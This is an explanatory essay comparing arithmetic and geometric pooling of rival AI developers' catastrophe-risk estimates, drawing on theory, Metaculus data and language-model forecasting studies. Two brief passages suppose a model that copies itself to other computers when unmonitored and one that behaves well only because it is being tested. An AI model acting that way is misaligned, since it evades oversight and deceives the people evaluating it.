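The last case involves whole distributions instead of single probabilities. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, you and a colleague start with the same beliefs about a coin. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in 100 others. If each of you then states a probability for every possible bias of the coin, the geometric pool of the two distributions is what either of you would have believed after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The full record is 100 heads in 200, so the pool is centred correctly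 but treats the evidence as half as strong as it is. Averaging the distributions does worse, because it produces one peak near 30% and another near 70%, even though half of all the tosses were heads.

This argument seems to favour geometric pooling when the two of you report whole distributions, but it favours arithmetic averaging when you each report only the chance that the next toss lands heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that pooling the distributions geometrically is then equivalent to taking the arithmetic average of the two predictions, and that the equivalence is exact for samples of equal size and a wide family of priors. Developers who report one probability each are like people predicting the next toss, so the argument favours averaging their estimates.

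One advantage of counting only half of the evidence is that a group can safely pool repeatedly. Suppose you toss heads and your colleague tosses tails, and you combine your beliefs by multiplying them. Then you both toss tails and multiply again. The first two tosses now count twice, so the result reflects two heads in six tosses instead of the actual one in four. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion at one in four. Developers who met before every release would have the same problem, because their estimates would still be based on much of what they knew at the previous meeting.

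### The cost of the wrong rule

Tammet and colleagues also simulated 100,000 rounds in each world to measure how much worse a mismatched rule scores. The table gives the average increase in the log score over that of the best possible forecast, in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| How the reports arise | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternatives applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
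| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources double their log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In betting terms, someone who used the arithmetic pool to bet repeatedly at even odds, when the evidence was independent, would have 54% as much money as a perfectly informed bettor after ten rounds and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. With a prior of 30%, multiplying the odds without dividing out the prior lost 0.056 bits.

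Using the wrong average causes only a small loss in this table, but most of the simulated reports were moderate. If the true probability is 5.05% and a group uses 1.04%, it loses 0.058 bits, about thirty times the average loss from geometric pooling in the first row. If the true probability is 1.04% and the group uses 5.05%, it loses 0.035 bits.

Rival developers probably share some of their evidence but not all of it. In another simulation, each report drew on one observation that both sources had seen and one that only the reporting source had seen. The researchers multiplied each source's log odds by a common coefficient and added the results. A coefficient of 0.5 gives the geometric pool, and a coefficient of 1 is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The best coefficient was 0.6, a mild form of extremizing, and it still lost 0.044 bits. No single coefficient worked well in every round,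 because the right correction depended on what the shared observation was.

Chen and colleagues get a similar number by looking for the rule with the smallest worst-case error. They assume two experts with independent evidence and a prior that the person combining the forecasts doesn't know. The error is the average squared distance from the forecast of someone who knows everything about the set-up. With a coefficient of 0.585, the error never exceeds 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for averaging, and no rule can have a worst-case error below 0.0234. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the rule with this coefficient gives 0.48%.

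This is an advantage over averaging in general, but it is weak support for 0.48%. A squared error of 0.0255 corresponds to a miss of 16 percentage points, so the guarantee hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.5% from one of 5%. The rule's worst case has a prior of about 66%, far from any plausible prior for a catastrophe. If nothing is known about how the experts' evidence is related, ignoring the experts and always answering 50% gives the best guarantee.

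### When the second forecast matters more than the first

The philosopher Toby Ord has an example in which every one of these rules fails. Players A, B and C each receive one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King, and whoever has the King wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the King, so C must have it. The right answer is 100%, but both averages give 50%. Multiplying the odds and dividing out the prior of one third gives 67%, because the players' cards are not independent evidence.

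Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric pool as a default, responded to the example by citing a condition from Neyman's work that each additional forecast should add less information than the one before. The card game violates this condition. Before anyone speaks, the best forecast for C is one third, with an expected Brier score of 0.222. Hearing from A lowers the expected score to 0.167, and then hearing from B lowers it to zero. B's forecast lowers the score three times as much as A's, although the two players are in identical positions.

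*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which Neyman wrote with the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden, explains why some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event is that the bits differ. Each expert says 50% whatever she sees, although the two bits together determine the answer. If experts' information can take any form, no pooling rule can guarantee a useful result.

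It seems reasonable to assume diminishing returns for most of what developers know, since a second company's tests of a similar model will repeat much of what the first company found. But one company might know, for example, that a model tries to copy itself to other computers when nobody is monitoring it, and another might know of a gap in the monitoring. Each could reasonably give a low estimate, and pooling the two low estimates wouldn't reveal the danger. Companies can find such combinations only by sharing their reasons as well as their estimates.

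Short of that, they could also ask one another to predict what the others will report, an approach Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) study in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*. Suppose two experts are estimating a sum of independent signals that average zero. Both see a signal of 3. One also sees a private signal of 1 and reports 4, and the other sees a private signal of 2 and reports 5. The correct total is 6, but someone who knows only the two reports can't tell how much of them is shared. If the first expert predicts the second's report, she will say 3, because she expects the other private signal to be zero. Her prediction reveals the shared part, which can then be subtracted so that it is counted only once, giving 4 + 5 − 3 = 6.

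This method recovers all the information with one well-chosen question per expert. With fewer questions, the error falls in proportion to the number asked. The proof covers sums of signals, not probabilities, and assumes the experts know how the signals arise. A rough version could still help developers. If the company that says 0.1% expected its rival to say 0.2%, the rival's 10% must come from something the first company has not considered. If it expected 10%, the two companies probably know the same facts and interpret them differently.

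### Public evidence and the order of pooling

A different way to choose a rule is to list properties that a good rule should have. Neyman describes three, and no pooling rule has them all:

- Unanimity preservation: if every developer gives the same probabilities, so does the pool.
- Eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that developers give to that event.
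- External Bayesianity: when evidence arrives whose strength everyone agrees on, it makes no difference whether the group pools before or after updating on it.

Both pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if all developers give the same probability, the pooled probability is the same. With more than two possible outcomes, arithmetic averaging, weighted or unweighted, is the only rule that also satisfies eventwise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the developers' probabilities for that event. But averaging is not externally Bayesian, because updating on shared evidence before pooling can give a different result from updating afterwards. Albert Madansky introduced external Bayesianity in 1964, and Christian Genest proved in 1984 that geometric pooling has this property.

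Suppose that, after the two companies give their estimates, an outside laboratory publishes a finding that both consider ten times as likely if the release would end in catastrophe as if it would not. The companies' estimates rise to 0.99% and 52.6%. The geometric pool of these is 9.5%, the same as the result of updating the earlier pool of 1.04%. The arithmetic pool is 26.8% if the companies update first and 34.7% if they pool first. A group that averages could therefore get different numbers from the same information depending on whether it met before or after the finding came out, and a member who wanted a particular result would have a reason to argue about when to meet.

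Mennen considers external Bayesianity undesirable in a rule that always weights everyone equally. If two experts gave a finding different chances of occurring, the finding is evidence about the experts, and their weights should change. In the example, suppose the finding had a 50% chance of appearing if the release would end in catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise. The pessimist would have given it a 9.5% chance and the optimist 5.0%. Under the mixture reading, the pessimist's weight should rise from 50% to 65%. With these new weights, averaging the updated estimates gives 34.7%, the same as averaging first and then updating, so the order no longer matters. Geometric pooling now depends on the order, giving 17.8% if the estimates are updated first and 9.5% if they are pooled first.

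This objection is strong if the weights stand for the chance that each developer is right, but weaker if they stand for something else. Companies that agreed on equal weights to give each company an equal voice would not change them after every finding, and for such a group it is useful that the timing of a meeting cannot affect the result. As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, external Bayesianity concerns only evidence that everyone learns, so it does not cover developers' private test results.

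### Adding up the ways a catastrophe could happen

Eventwise independence matters when a group divides an event into kinds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, another 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third 25%, 25% and 50%. By symmetry, each event should get one third, and averaging the probabilities gives that result. Geometric pooling, applied to each event separately, gives each one 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

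A commenter replied that the group could rescale the three figures to add up to 100%, which restores one third each. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions the group had asked. It would be 32.5% if the experts considered only A, and 33.3% if they also considered B and C. Since everyone could foresee this increase before hearing the answers about B and C, those answers can't be evidence for A.

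The discrepancy can be much larger for small risks. Suppose the optimistic company splits its 0.1% into 0.09% for deliberate misuse and 0.01% for loss of control of the model, while the pessimistic company splits its 10% into 1% and 9%.

| Method | Misuse | Loss of control | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.545% | 4.505% | 5.05% |
| Geometric pool of each kind, then added | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.61% |
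| Geometric pool of misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe, rescaled to 100% | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.63% |
| Geometric pool of catastrophe as a whole | not asked | not asked | 1.04% |

Asking about two kinds of catastrophe lowers the geometric pool by about 40%, although neither company has changed its estimate of the total. Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100% but does not return the pool to 1.04%. The pool falls because the companies also disagree about which kind is more likely, and the geometric pool is low wherever one of them gives a low figure.

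A group that needs only the total can avoid the problem by agreeing on one definition of catastrophe and pooling once. This is harder when members want to know which danger to guard against, because the geometrically pooled figures for each danger will not add up to the total. Averaging has a clear advantage here because its figures do add up.

### What the scoring rule has to do with it

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) links each pooling rule to a way of scoring forecasts. A forecast p gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The first score minus the second is 2p − 1 under the Brier score, with higher scores counted as better, and ln p − ln(1 − p), the log odds, under the log score. Averaging 2p − 1 over the forecasters gives the arithmetic pool, and averaging the log odds gives the geometric pool.

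Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and you know nothing else. If you picked one at random and repeated her forecast, your expected Brier score would be 0.53 if the event happened and 0.13 if it didn't. If you forecast the average of 30%, your scores would be 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way. Any other forecast would improve less in one of the two cases, so the average has the largest guaranteed improvement.

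With the log score, where lower is better, picking an estimate at random scores 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. The geometric pool of 25% now gives the best guarantee. It scores 1.386 and 0.288, about 0.11 better in both cases.

Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. The difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% is large under the log score but very small under the Brier score. Neyman suggests that a person's reasons for choosing a scoring rule should also lead them to the matching pool. On this view, developers who think it matters greatly whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 have a reason to use the log score, and therefore to pool geometrically.

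However, pooling is only guaranteed to do better than picking an expert at random, and the pooled figure may still differ from the true probability. Tammet and colleagues note that once the true probability is known, reporting it is the best strategy under the Brier score, the log score and every other rule that rewards honesty. A group therefore can't use a scoring rule to determine whether its estimates are alternatives or pieces of evidence.

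The two pools also differ in how well they do under each other's score. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the average does better than picking one of the estimates at random under both scores, whether or not there is a catastrophe. Under the Brier score, the geometric pool does slightly better than a random pick if there is no catastrophe (0.0001 against 0.0050) but considerably worse if there is one (0.98 against 0.90). A group that is unsure which score reflects its values therefore has some reason to prefer the average.

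### Which situation are rival developers in?

Sevilla proposes averaging the probabilities when they come from mutually exclusive assumptions, and pooling the odds when they are experts' all-considered views. For example, someone might make one estimate of when very capable AI will arrive assuming it is built with today's methods, and another assuming it comes from computer simulations of brains. These estimates are conditional on different assumptions, so averaging them, weighted by how likely each assumption is, follows from ordinary probability theory. An expert giving an all-considered view has already taken the alternatives into account.

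Some of the disagreement about AI risk seems to come from different theories. One developer may believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use, while another believes that a capable model might behave well only because it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. Discussion barely changed the views of participants in the 2022 tournament, so they also seem to have disagreed about more than facts that one side lacked.

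But a company can hold a theory without being certain of it, and its overall estimate puts an upper limit on the chance it gives the rival theory. If the optimistic company gives a chance w to the theory on which the risk is 10%, its overall estimate must be at least w × 10%. If that estimate is 0.1%, the company gives the rival theory at most a 1% chance. The group can ask the company whether it believes this. If the company says that its rival has a 20% chance of being right, its overall estimate should have been at least 2%, and the 0.1% was only the risk according to its own theory.

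If the company does stand by 1%, averaging with equal weights still gives the rival theory a 50% chance. Supporters of the geometric pool can fairly object that this discards a considered judgment. Supporters of averaging can reply that the group has to judge for itself which company is right, and that a company's confidence in its own theory is weak evidence that the theory is true. If the companies seem equally reliable on the question, the group may have no better weights than equal ones.

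Shared evidence does not by itself make the geometric pool correct either. A commenter on Mennen's essay simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence and stop at different, unknown times, so the last to stop knows everything the others know. Averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had watched longest. This resembles a group of developers who differ only in how long they have tested a model. But the simulated stream started at 50%. If it had started at 1%, estimates of 0.1% and 10% would be about equally far from the start in log odds, and there would be little reason to think the lower one came from the better-informed developer.

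When the evidence is fully repeated and everyone reads it correctly, both averaging and geometric pooling are exact. When the evidence is independent and the prior is 50%, neither is exact, but the geometric pool is closer. These results are compatible with earlier work, which Frongillo and colleagues summarize as favouring averaging for redundant information and logarithmic (geometric) pooling for independent sources.

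The two situations can also occur together. Suppose three developers share one theory and estimate 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, while two others share a rival theory and estimate 5% and 10%. Following Sevilla's distinction, the group could take the geometric mean of the odds within each camp, which gives 0.2% and 7.1%, and then the arithmetic mean of those two probabilities. The result is 3.7% if the theories are equally likely, or 3.0% if they are weighted by the number of developers who hold them. The geometric pool of all five estimates is 0.85%. Most of the gap between 0.85% and 3.7% comes from treating the theories as alternatives, and much less from the choice of weights.

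## Which rule has produced more accurate forecasts?

In theory, the right rule depends on how the estimates arose, which a group of developers may not be able to find out. It is more practical to apply both rules to past questions with known answers and compare the scores. For human forecasters, the geometric pool has usually been more accurate than the arithmetic pool, with a Brier score about 5% lower in the most detailed comparison. Most of that advantage probably arose because the crowd was underconfident and the geometric pool gave more confident forecasts. For language models, neither rule has been consistently more accurate.

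### Trivia and geopolitics

*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports an early test. Eleven groups of four people gave probabilities for 100 trivia questions, and the two pools were about equally accurate. The individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, so the pools can't have been far apart on most questions. For example, if four people say 5%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the arithmetic pool is 31% and the geometric pool is 25%.

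Differences of that size are hard to detect. Suppose the true probability is 30% on every question, and the geometric pool gives 30% while the arithmetic pool gives 36%. The arithmetic pool's Brier score is then worse by 0.06², or 0.0036, on average. Luck has a much larger effect on any single question, because the arithmetic pool scores 0.080 better if the event happens and 0.040 worse if it doesn't. It would take about 930 independent questions for the true difference to reach twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out chance. If the pools were only three points apart, it would take about 3,700. With 100 questions, the pools would have to be about 18 points apart to meet the same standard.

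*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. The geometric pool had a better Brier score than the arithmetic pool or the median, though some more complex methods beat it. The best method was an extremized geometric pool. Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 2 turns 30% into 16% and 70% into 84%.

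Sixty-nine events is a small sample, however many people forecast them, and Satopää and colleagues scored the factor on the same data they used to fit it. The essay *Aggregating forecasts* puts the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92. The lower end turns a pool of 30% into 27%, and the upper end turns it into 3.5%. The result therefore supports some extremizing but gives little guidance on how much. According to the essay, the method did well even though the real forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions.

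### 847 questions on Metaculus

The most detailed comparison uses Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and can update their forecasts until a question closes. In 2021 the user SimonM downloaded 847 resolved yes-or-no questions and scored several rules for combining the forecasts. The typical question had 78 forecasters. SimonM scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with the site's weights, which favour the people who updated most recently.

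| Pooling rule | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier score, recency weights | Log score, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The geometric pool was more accurate than the median, which was more accurate than the arithmetic pool, under both scores and both kinds of weights. With equal weights, the geometric pool's Brier score was 6% lower than the arithmetic pool's. Based on the log scores, the geometric pool gave a typical probability of 66.4% to the actual outcome, compared with 64.5% for the arithmetic pool.

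The observed difference in average Brier score, 0.008, is probably not due to chance. Even if the two pools were typically eight percentage points apart, chance would move the average difference by only about 0.002. But that calculation treats the questions as independent, and many questions on a site like Metaculus concern the same elections, wars and epidemics.

Weighting made more difference than the choice of rule. Switching from equal weights to recency weights lowered the arithmetic pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric pool did. The recency-weighted arithmetic pool (0.122) was also clearly better than the equally weighted geometric pool (0.130). Metaculus's own prediction, which also takes account of forecasters' track records, scored 0.110 and 0.359, although on only 722 questions. SimonM later noted that it had started to do worse.

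A comparison like this can mislead by favoring a rule that happens to offset a bias in the forecasts. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which can give "yes" and "no" a combined probability of less than 100%, scored slightly better than the geometric pool, at 0.128 against 0.130. SimonM explained that Metaculus users overestimated how many questions would resolve "yes", and that this rule happens to give low answers. Sevilla tested the explanation by swapping "yes" and "no" in every question, and the rule's scores became much worse. When he later repeated the original comparison, the rule's lead had disappeared.

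So a rule can be more accurate because it cancels out a bias in a particular crowd. The geometric pool may have benefited a little from the same bias. Only about 36% of Metaculus questions resolved "yes", so most forecasts were probably below 50%, where the geometric pool is lower than the arithmetic pool.

### More accurate or just more confident?

Mennen, who favours averaging probabilities, has a more general explanation. The geometric pool is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic pool. If a crowd is underconfident, with forecasts too close to 50%, any rule that gives more extreme forecasts will tend to score better. The geometric pool's record would then be weak evidence that log odds are the right thing to average.

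A crowd's average can easily be underconfident even when its members are not. For example, suppose two calibrated forecasters start from 50%, find independent evidence, and reach 60% and 95%. The arithmetic pool is 78% and the geometric pool is 84%, but the correct probability given both pieces of evidence is 97%. Extremizing either pool would therefore help more than switching between them.

Metaculus users seem to have been underconfident at first. SimonM reported that, by the site's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards.

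Sevilla tested Mennen's explanation by extremizing both pools. He tried factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best for each pool. The two then had identical Brier scores, while the geometric pool kept a small lead in log score. He later ran a similar comparison on 899 questions, with these results:

| Weights | Pool | Brier and log scores before extremizing | Best factor | Brier and log scores after extremizing |
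|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | Arithmetic | 0.122, 0.392 | 1.60 | 0.112, 0.355 |
| Recency | Geometric | 0.116, 0.370 | 1.55 | 0.111, 0.350 |
| Equal | Arithmetic | 0.138, 0.439 | 1.60 | 0.127, 0.399 |
| Equal | Geometric | 0.130, 0.410 | 1.50 | 0.126, 0.391 |

With recency weights, extremizing shrank the geometric pool's lead from 0.006 to 0.001 in Brier score and from 0.022 to 0.005 in log score. Mennen's explanation therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the lead. The remaining 0.001 in Brier score could easily be chance. Sevilla takes the remaining lead in log score as a sign that averaging log odds handles extreme forecasts better, since the log score is more sensitive to them. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.005 is weak evidence for it.

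The factors were also chosen in hindsight. As SimonM objected, some factor will always improve a set of past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, and a crowd that has learned to be more confident no longer needs the correction. In SimonM's table, extremizing by 2.5 barely changed the geometric pool's Brier score but worsened its log score from 0.409 to 0.430 with equal weights, because it made some of the wrong forecasts very confident.

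A fairer test is to choose the extremizing factor from the previous 100 questions and apply it to the next one. When SimonM did this, the extremized pool, the plain geometric pool and the median performed almost equally well over about 200 questions, with the extremized pool marginally ahead. Sevilla had estimated about a 70% chance that extremizing would win over the next 100 questions, and SimonM offered to bet against him at those odds.

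If underconfidence fully explained the geometric pool's lead, that lead should have shrunk as Metaculus users became better calibrated. On the 330 most recent questions in one of SimonM's analyses, with recency weights, the geometric pool had a Brier score of 0.090 and a log score of 0.290, compared with 0.094 and 0.310 for the arithmetic pool. The lead in Brier score was smaller than before (0.004 instead of 0.006), but the lead in log score had hardly changed. This counts somewhat against Mennen's explanation. However, Metaculus displays the median of the crowd's forecasts, and an arithmetic pool of the same forecasts tends to be closer to 50%. The arithmetic pool may therefore have stayed underconfident after the median became well calibrated.

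The results of extremizing also depend on the probability it moves forecasts away from. Sevilla tried a factor of about 1.73, which he took from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work instead of fitting it to the data. Moving the recency-weighted geometric pool away from 50% gave scores of 0.111 and 0.351, about the same as with the fitted factor. Moving it away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", gave 0.106 and 0.340, the best scores of any method he tried.

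The two versions can move a forecast in opposite directions. A pool of 40% falls to 33% if the starting point is 50%, but rises to 43% if it is 36%. Sevilla knew the 36% share only because the questions had already resolved, though he found it had been fairly stable over time. Changing the starting point improved the log score by 0.011, about twice the remaining difference between the two extremized pools.

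### Results for the average and the median

The arithmetic average did better than the geometric pool in at least one human dataset. In the data from *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the arithmetic average of the probabilities beat their geometric mean and every power mean of the odds, however many forecasts went into it. A power mean raises each number to some power, averages the results and then reverses the power. A power of 1 gives the arithmetic average, and powers close to 0 approach the geometric mean.

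This may be partly because the participants in those groups were chosen at random. A random group is likely to include some people who are confident without having thought much about the question, and the geometric pool gives them extra influence. On Metaculus, by contrast, people choose which questions to forecast and can see what others think. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the general pattern that the better rule depends on whether the crowd is too cautious or too confident.

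The median generally had a better Brier score than the average, or arithmetic pool, in a study of geopolitical forecasts by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. The forecasts came from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers compared the two rules on the first thirty forecasts for each question, provided all thirty had arrived within two weeks. They attribute the median's better scores to its resistance to outliers.

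The study did not test the geometric pool, but its result gives that pool some indirect support. If 25 of the 30 forecasters say 5% and the other five say 50%, the median is 5%, the geometric pool is 7.9% and the arithmetic pool is 12.5%. When a few moderate forecasts pull the average away from a confident majority, the geometric pool moves less than the arithmetic pool. If a few forecasters are extremely confident instead, the geometric pool can move further, and the median is the safer choice.

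Karvetski and colleagues also found that selecting forecasters improved accuracy, most clearly when they kept only the ten or twenty who ranked highest on past accuracy or on the quality of their written explanations across the season. Accuracy in one season strongly predicted accuracy in the next, with an average correlation of 0.70. Selection improved the average more often than the median, partly because the median already limits the effect of poor forecasts. As on Metaculus, the choice of forecasters mattered at least as much as the formula.

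### Ensembles of language models

Language models make it possible to compare pooling rules on far more forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench, which collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data such as stock prices. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. Within each group they found the model with the best Brier score and pooled every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They repeated this with groups that shared at least 4,000 questions, which left 97 pairs.

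| Share of pairs whose pooled Brier score … | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the group's best model (1,121 pairs) | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Came within 5% of the best model (1,121 pairs) | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Matched or beat both models in the pair (1,121 pairs) | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Matched or beat the group's best model (97 pairs) | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Came within 5% of the best model (97 pairs) | 18.6% | 14.4% |
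| Matched or beat both models in the pair (97 pairs) | 73.2% | 51.5% |

The arithmetic pool leads in five of the six rows, although most of the differences are small. The geometric pool did slightly better on calibration, matching or beating the best model for 27.9% of the 1,121 pairs, against 24.2% for the arithmetic pool. The same models and questions appear many times, so the pairs are not independent, and a difference such as 70 pairs against 52 in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference is clearest in the last row, where the arithmetic pool improved on both models in 71 of 97 pairs and the geometric pool in 50.

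These results fit Mennen's explanation, because many of the models seem to have been too confident. Peng and colleagues also fitted weights for each rule on half of the questions and scored the weighted rules on the other half. In the log odds version, the two weights need not add up to 1, and their sum works like an extremizing factor. For the best pair in each of the nine groups with 4,000 shared questions, the sum was between 0.65 and 0.85. The best correction therefore pulled the forecasts towards 50%, whereas on Metaculus it pushed them away. A mildly extremized rule, equivalent to a factor of 1.12, matched or beat both models in 54% of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 61.5% for the plain geometric pool.

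Most of the models in the nine groups date from 2024 and early 2025. In the groups with newer models, the fitted sums were mostly close to 1, so the plain geometric pool was about as confident as it should have been. Much of the arithmetic pool's lead may therefore be due to the faults of older models.

The fitted versions favour using probabilities much more strongly. A weighted sum of the probabilities matched or beat the best model in 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 7.5% for a weighted sum of the log odds. But the weights on the probabilities don't have to add up to 1 either, so the fitted rule is not really an average.

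In one of the larger groups, pooling Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large gave a Brier score of 0.148 with weighted probabilities and 0.170 with weighted log odds. The best single model in the group scored 0.177. The fitted weights on the two models' probabilities were 0.52 and 0.14, which add up to 0.66, so when both models forecast 60%, the pooled forecast is 40%. The weights on their log odds were 0.43 and 0.34, which give 58%. Weighting probabilities can therefore turn a shared "probably yes" into "probably no", which weighting log odds cannot do if the weights are positive.

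A rule that can lower every forecast has a large advantage if the models' forecasts lean too far toward "yes", as the fitted weights suggest they did. The same kind of bias helped the geometric mean of raw probabilities on Metaculus, but here it helps arithmetic pooling. The fitted results are good evidence for correcting forecasts with past data, but not for choosing the plain arithmetic pool over the plain geometric pool.

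Peng and colleagues mention a similar finding by Igor Douven, who combined the forecasts of fifteen language models in 2026. Logistic regression and neural networks trained on past questions did better than both the individual language models and the classical pooling rules.

The evidence is also mixed for pooling several forecasts from the same model. For *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting agent that searches the web, keeps a running summary of the evidence and submits a probability. He ran it five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions, which had 791 outcomes in total because some questions ask about several dates. Combining the runs improved accuracy under either rule. Averaging the log odds improved it slightly more, but Murphy notes in an appendix that it "does not consistently outperform arithmetic averaging".

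Five runs of one model often produce forecasts so similar that the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. In a related experiment where the agent had access to market prices, the standard deviation between runs on market questions averaged three percentage points. For runs centred on 20% with that spread, the arithmetic and geometric pools differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Murphy suggests that averaging log odds might still help in practice because it keeps forecasts further from 50% when the runs agree, and because it is less affected by a failed run, which counts as a forecast of 50%. If four runs forecast 95% and one fails, the arithmetic pool drops to 86%, while the geometric pool drops only to 91%. The second advantage has nothing to do with combining real opinions, and leaving out the failed run would be simpler.

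### How much the choice of rule matters

Differences of 0.005 or 0.02 in an average score are easier to interpret in terms of bets. Suppose two people bet on 100 Metaculus questions at the same odds, and before each question, each divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to a forecast. The ratio of their final wealth depends only on the difference between their average log scores.

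| Difference between the two bettors' forecasts | Difference in log score | Ratio of wealth after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recency weights instead of equal weights, both arithmetic | 0.046 | about 100 |
| Geometric instead of arithmetic pool, both with recency weights | 0.022 | about 9 |
| The same, with both pools extremized by their best factors | 0.005 | about 1.6 |

The geometric pool's advantage is therefore useful to someone who makes many forecasts and can't check whether the crowd is underconfident. Someone who can check would gain more by correcting the crowd's confidence directly, and would then have little reason to prefer either pool. The choice will rarely matter on a single question, at least when the forecasts are as moderate as those in SimonM's Metaculus comparison, which used a scale from 1% to 99%.

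For ordinary questions, the geometric pool is a reasonable default with human forecasters, while the evidence from language models slightly favours the arithmetic pool. Good information about who is forecasting matters more than either preference. A group has a reason to use the more extreme rule if it knows its members have been too cautious in the past, and the more moderate rule if they have been too confident.

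## Does the forecasting record apply to small risks of unprecedented events?

The evidence that geometric pooling of human forecasts is modestly more accurate than arithmetic pooling comes mostly from questions about politics, wars and epidemics that were resolved within months. Few of those questions were about unprecedented events, and forecasters rarely disagreed on them by a factor of a hundred. The record is therefore weak evidence about which method is more accurate when one company estimates 0.1% and another estimates 10%.

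### Forecasts below 1%

SimonM's Metaculus comparison used a 1%–99% scale, so a forecaster who believed 0.1% had to enter 1%. This removed most of the disagreement that matters here before anyone scored a forecast. Pooling 1% with 10% gives 5.5% arithmetically and 3.2% geometrically, so the arithmetic pool is 1.7 times the geometric one. If the forecaster could have entered 0.1%, it would have been 4.8 times.

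Tournament data have a similar limit. The experts in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) gave probabilities to two decimal places for 166 geopolitical events between September 2011 and May 2013. An expert who thought an event had a 0.1% chance had to enter 0 or 1%, and no forecast could extend more than about nineteen months ahead.

No study seems to have scored the two pools on people's forecasts of events they considered less than about 5% likely. The nearest evidence comes from earthquake models. *GEAR1* (2015) estimates how often shallow earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 9 occur everywhere on Earth, so it assigns a tiny probability to almost every place in any given year. It combines two forecasts, one based on 4,602 past earthquakes and the other on satellite measurements of how fast the ground deforms. The seismologists tried linear blends, which correspond to arithmetic pooling,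 and log-linear blends, which average the logarithms of the two rates and are almost the same as geometric pooling when probabilities are small. They preferred a log-linear blend with 60% of the weight on past earthquakes, which did best.

The blend forecast the earthquakes of 2005 to 2012 better than either of the two models it combined, but its makers had tuned it to those years. Bird (2018), in *Ranking some global forecasts with the Kagan information score*, reports that it also outperformed both models over three years of new earthquakes.

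This is evidence that geometric pooling can work for very small probabilities. However, the scores that the seismologists used to choose the blend hardly depend on the total number of earthquakes. They measure whether a forecast puts earthquakes in the right places, so a blend that was five times too low everywhere would have scored almost as well as one with the correct total. Seismologists can get the total from the historical record, but AI developers have no such record, and the overall level of risk is what they disagree about.

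### How scores weigh different thresholds

Even with suitable questions, the usual measures of accuracy would barely separate the two pools. The crudest measure counts how often a forecast is on the right side of 50%. Tammet and colleagues note that for reports of 30% and 80%, the formulas they study give results from 55% to 86%, but four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%. Pools of 1.04% and 5.05% are both far below 50%, so by this measure they would be equally accurate whatever happened.

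The Brier and log scores do better because they cover every threshold at once. To see how, consider a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss of 1. It is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above c, so c is the decision threshold. A forecast can lead to two kinds of mistake:

- If the forecast is above c and nothing happens, the precaution was unnecessary and wasted c.
- If the forecast is at or below c and the loss occurs, the decision-maker loses 1 instead of c, which is an avoidable loss of 1 − c.

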